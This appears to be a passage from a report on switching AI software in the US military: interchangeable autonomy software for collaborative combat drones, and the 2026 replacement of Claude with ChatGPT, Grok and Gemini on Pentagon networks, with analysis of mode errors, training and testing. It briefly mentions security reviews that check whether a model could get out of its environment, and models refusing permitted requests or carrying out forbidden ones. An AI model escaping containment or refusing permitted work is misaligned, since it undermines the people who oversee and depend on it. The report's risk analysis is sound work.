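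Under this plan, most fighter pilots will probably use one supplier's software throughout a flight, but that software may have changed since their last flight. Helfrich wants the programme to respond to operators "every single day", so new versions could arrive often. Even an improved version could lead a pilot who has learned the old one to make mistakes.

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes the Air Force's statement that the pilot issued "high-level tactical directives" to a single drone, whose software carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. High-level orders save the pilot work but leave more for the software to decide, so two systems can differ more in how they carry out the same order.

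Several of the drones flew in formation under Hivemind on 26 October, Comoglio (2026) reported in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*. They also carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, according to Stassis (2026) in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. Drones that coordinate among themselves could spare the pilot from directing each one. Shield AI's production contract aims partly to reduce operators' workload, according to Halldale Group's *Air Force Awards Contract for Autonomous Aircraft Software*.

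Switching would be more complicated in a group of drones. If one drone in a group of four changed its AI pilot, two companies' programs would have to work together in the air, and the fighter pilot would have to remember which drone had changed. Switching all four at once would avoid both problems but expose the whole group to any fault in the new software.

### Cropsey's warning

On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the Air Force's acquisition office, said that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators in general. He then said of the drones, "I think we risk drowning people in the data". Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, notes that past proposals have ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter, and that designers have focused on tablet-like touchscreens for controlling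 them.

The warning was about the amount of information, but a pilot would also have to keep track of software changes. Cropsey wants directing the drones to feel as simple as using a phone, whose screen hides the complicated electronics. That would reduce workload, but an interface that hides too much could also hide a change of software. In the ship example, a simple display could leave out the software's name and version and still show the pilot where the drone was going and when it would be back.

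### Competition against training

The Air Force wants interchangeable software mainly to avoid depending on one supplier. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026), Helfrich describes a competition in which the best software can go onto any compliant aircraft, whoever wrote it. Anduril's return to the contest is early evidence that the approach keeps rivals interested. The Air Force also plans to pay a supplier's full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs. If pilots' feedback covers how predictable the drone is, suppliers will have a financial reason to make it behave predictably.

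According to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the standard also lets software move between types of aircraft in hours instead of months. But Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that connecting Hivemind to a new aircraft takes weeks. Either pace would let the Air Force replace a disappointing product without waiting for a new drone.

The Air Force can get nearly all of these benefits by changing the software on the ground, where crews have time for a briefing. Switching in flight has narrower uses. A second system could take over if the first failed, or handle a phase of the mission it was better at. A backup system would take over while the pilot was also dealing with the failure, so its safest first task would be something simple that every pilot had practised, such as flying the drone home.

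Even changes on the ground require training. A hypothetical squadron has 30 pilots and receives 12 updates a year. If every pilot spends two hours in a simulator after each update, the squadron needs 30 × 12 × 2 = 720 simulator hours a year. If pilots train only for the three updates that change how the drone carries out an order, it needs 180.

To find those three, the Air Force could give the old and new versions the same orders in simulation and list the differences a pilot would notice. If pilots choose their orders from a fixed list, testers could try every one, which nobody can do with the requests people type to a chatbot. They would still have to sample the situations where a pilot might give each order.

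Pilots may also have to direct drones they didn't train with. Trevithick reports that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want to pass control of their drones to one another during operations. If the services choose different suppliers or install updates at different times, a pilot could receive a drone with unfamiliar software even though nobody had switched the software during the flight.

The Air Force could reduce the training by requiring every supplier's AI pilot to carry out the most common orders in the same way, for example by keeping the same minimum distance from an unidentified ship. A few such rules would remove some of the most dangerous surprises. Too many would leave suppliers little room to develop better tactics, which is much of the reason for having them compete.

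## The Pentagon's move from one language model to several

During 2026, the US military changed the language models its staff use in two settings. For unclassified work, it added ChatGPT and Grok to a website that had offered only Google's Gemini, and staff can choose among the three. On classified networks, it replaced Anthropic's Claude with several other models, whether or not Claude's users wanted to change.

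These models mostly write text, whereas the software in the combat drones controls where an aircraft flies. A mode error with these models would usually mean that someone trusts text they should have checked, but on classified networks, people use some of that text to help plan air strikes.

### GenAI.mil: three chatbots on one website

The unclassified website, GenAI.mil, opened on 9 December 2025 with a military version of Gemini. A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on work computers, and some staff had never heard of the project, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

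The number of users grew quickly anyway. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, counted 80,000 AI users in December and 1.5 million by June. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, gives 1.7 million for early July. The Pentagon, which has more than 3 million personnel, was still quoting that figure at the end of August. It includes everyone who has joined, so it doesn't show how many people use the site in a normal week.

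On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to its AI site. It recommends ChatGPT Mil for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and suggests Grok for tasks such as market research and managing supply chains. Staff may enter sensitive but unclassified information into any of the site's three chatbots. OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they didn't want to use the site's models for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

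Staff choose the chatbot themselves. One defence official told Nextgov that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for text, and wanted people to be able to use whichever they preferred for a task. In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Lopez suggests asking Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok for "a first, second and third opinion".

So people on GenAI.mil, unlike Grok Bot's customers, should know which company's product they are using. They may not know exactly which model is answering, though, and neither of the August announcements gives a version number. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) describes the arrival of Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro on the site in April, so a note that "Gemini" wrote a memo that spring doesn't identify the model.

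Grok adds another setting, with modes called Auto, Fast and Expert. Auto presumably lets the software decide how much reasoning a question needs. Someone might choose Fast for a routine email and later paste in a long contract without changing the mode. Norman saw people make a similar mistake with the settings on the office copier.

The Pentagon offers free training for each of the three tools, live and on demand. The site also gives some guidance, with a green banner about what staff may share and a reminder to double-check everything the tool provides, according to AFMC Command News. But DefenseScoop reported that when the site opened, some users and experts worried about a lack of rigorous training and evaluation beforehand.

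For now, the site's limits also reduce the damage a mode error could do. One US official complained in September that other software couldn't connect to GenAI.mil and that it couldn't work inside an email inbox, which would keep any of its models from sending the wrong email.

### Claude on classified networks

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's security requirements for classified work. Its model Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks until early 2026, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and planning strikes. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven has more than 100,000 users.

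Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an agent. It sat on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons, but it could still affect a war by summarising information for decision-makers. Two sources told CBS News that the military had used it in its strikes on Iran.

The Pentagon dropped Claude because of a contract dispute. Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use, and argued that the uses Anthropic feared were already off limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged two such designations, made under different laws, in court. In August, a federal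 judge in California ruled that one was "illegal and baseless", according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, dated 20 November 2026, treats the request as still undecided and says the court will probably grant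 it.

### When Claude left Maven

On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days (by 2 September) at the latest. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. The rest of the work was slower, because staff had to disconnect Claude from each system separately and every replacement had to pass security reviews. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

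Different parts of the military moved at different speeds. On 17 March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to begin replacing the Anthropic products in use for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Three days later, a Marine Corps colonel said the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. In June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Air Force's research laboratory gave its contractors until 1 September to remove Anthropic's products, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

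On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all of the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

The move sounds less smooth in the BBC's account of 5 October, which *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) summarises in Korean. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude about two months later than planned because Claude was built into so many systems. The summary lists Maven among the places where the military had used Claude, but does not give the date it stopped.

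Both accounts can be true if Maven moved early and other systems moved late. By Michael's own figure, a tenth of the work still used Anthropic's models in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that by 11 October Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, was saying the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no operational impact.

Michael didn't give a date for Maven's change. Stanley's estimate in March suggests that it began no earlier than mid-April, and "months ago" in September suggests that it was over by about July. Between those dates, two people could have typed the same question into Maven and received answers from different models. This was more likely if one of them was a Marine.

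### The case for several models

Michael said the Pentagon's reliance on a single model would have been a mistake even if it had not fallen out with Anthropic. If the model had been Gemini, for example, and Google had fallen behind its competitors, the military would have been stuck with an inferior tool. He said the Pentagon needs several models because the leading one can change every month.

The dispute itself is probably better evidence for his argument. In February, a Pentagon official conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). If a second model had already been approved, either side could have ended the contract without disrupting the people who depended on Claude.

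The Pentagon could get that protection without asking staff to choose a model every day. It could test a second model and keep it ready while everyone keeps using the first. Offering staff a choice helps only if some models are better at certain jobs and staff know which ones.

Michael reported that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He concluded that the models "have different attributes depending on the mission". He may well be right, but he gave no figures for accuracy, and people can like a model that makes more mistakes. He had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a reason to present the change as a success. Sankar has a commercial reason to do the same, since he credits the ability to switch models with driving Palantir's growth.

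Asking several models the same question is a more promising use of the choice, because nobody has to know beforehand which is best. Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions wrongly 10% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

But models from different companies can share a weakness. Suppose that 5% of the questions rest on a misleading document that leads all three models to the same wrong answer, and that each model also errs on 5% of the rest. Each model is still wrong just under 10% of the time, but the majority is now wrong 5.7% of the time. Using three models reduces errors in both cases. In the second, though, all three agree on most of the remaining errors, so an analyst would have no warning of them.

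### What a change of model disturbs

People who had used Claude for months knew which prompts it handled badly and which answers needed checking. That knowledge lost much of its value when the model changed. Kahn feared that automation bias, the tendency to leave too much to a machine, would be slightly worse at first, while people learned the new model's faults. They would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Scientific American adds that experts would be the most exposed, since they had customised their work around Claude the most.

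Kahn made this forecast in March, before most of the change took place. It fits how players behaved in the assembly-line game, where they kept trusting an AI where it used to be right. As far as public accounts of the move show, nobody has published a measurement of whether the forecast came true on Maven.

A prompt tested on one model may fail on another without producing an error message. For example, an analyst might refine a prompt until Claude reliably lists unconfirmed sightings separately from confirmed ones, then use it with a new model that mixes the two lists when a report is long. The summary would look as tidy as before, so the analyst would have no particular reason to reread the reports.

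Refusals may also change from one model to the next, and a supplier's contract does not reliably predict them. A model may decline a request that the contract permits or carry out one that it forbids. Contract terms can also change. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash. An analyst used to a model that objects to doubtful requests may assume a request is fine because a more compliant model answers it.

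Grok also answers faster, which is useful when an analyst is waiting, but analysts still need the same time to read. Someone who used to check one summary while the model wrote the next may check less when the next one is already there.

Sankar said that preparing 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If the 50 people worked 40-hour weeks, the work per strike fell from about four hours to about 14 seconds. Other people may review the plan afterwards, and Sankar insists that AI isn't picking the targets. But at that speed, the planner has to trust most of what the software produces, so a change in the kinds of errors it makes would be hard to spot.

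Some staff also switch models every day without any decision by the Pentagon. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home was worth four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference mostly to GenAI.mil's lack of connections and agents rather than to the quality of its models. Someone in that position learns what to expect from AI by using one model at home, then brings those expectations to a different model at work that has fewer tools.

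### Security approval and testing for the task

ChatGPT Mil took more than six months to reach GenAI.mil. OpenAI announced it on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), and an OpenAI official later expected it to arrive in early July. A former defence official described the preparation to Nextgov as "arduous". One agency builds a separate computing environment for the model, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. The preparation also includes anticipating the kinds of requests people will make.

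A model that passes this process is safe to use with sensitive information. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* (2026) points out that passing doesn't show which of the three chatbots is most accurate on a supply report. The article argues that the Pentagon still has to set rules for matching models to tasks and reviewing their output. Until it does, staff have to rely on impressions, such as the defence official's view that Gemini is good for searching and ChatGPT for text.

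Training people on each tool separately may not prepare them to switch between tools. A course on Grok can teach people to use its modes, but someone switching from Gemini also needs to know what Gemini did well that Grok does badly.

While the Pentagon had both Claude and its possible replacements, testers could have given the new models a few hundred old tasks with known right answers and listed the differences. The public accounts don't show whether they did.

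If a new model makes no serious mistakes on 300 representative tasks, testers can be 95% confident that it makes one on less than 1% of tasks, because a model with a 1% rate would complete all 300 without one only about 5% of the time. But if each of Maven's 100,000 users asked one question a day, even a 1% rate would produce 1,000 serious mistakes a day. A test of this size can reveal common new errors, but people reviewing the work would still have to catch the rare ones.

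### Knowing which model was in use

If a strike goes wrong, investigators may need to know whether a language model produced any of the information behind it, and which one. The Pentagon or Palantir may have complete records. Without such records, investigators can't give the same model the same request to see whether it repeats the error. That makes it harder to tell whether the model was at fault, someone gave it old data, or someone misread a correct answer. They also can't check the model's other work or complain to the right company, as the law firm could when it knew which model had written a faulty clause. The officials' statements don't settle, for example, whether Claude or one of its replacements wrote a summary that Maven produced in June 2026.

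The person who read the summary may not be able to help. Sankar says the people who build AI applications on Palantir's software pick the models, which now include systems from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and models anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. An analyst who only uses a finished application may never have chosen a model or seen its name. Similarly, the McCain's captain ordered the transfer of the throttles but didn't see what the sailors had done on their screens.

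As with chatbots, a reliable record has to come from the software. Investigators would need the exact version, the mode, the prompt, the time and the documents the model received. The product name isn't enough, since "Gemini" covered more than one model in 2026 and "Grok" covers three modes. Keeping this record on a classified network takes storage and creates another sensitive file to protect.

The officials and reporters who have described the Pentagon's move haven't reported any mode error resulting from it, but this is only weak evidence that the change was safe. The only trace of a mode error with a language model may be a plausible summary that someone believed, and if nobody recorded which model wrote it, nobody can connect the mistake to the change. Much of Maven's work is also secret, so the public might not hear about a mistake even if investigators traced it to a new model.
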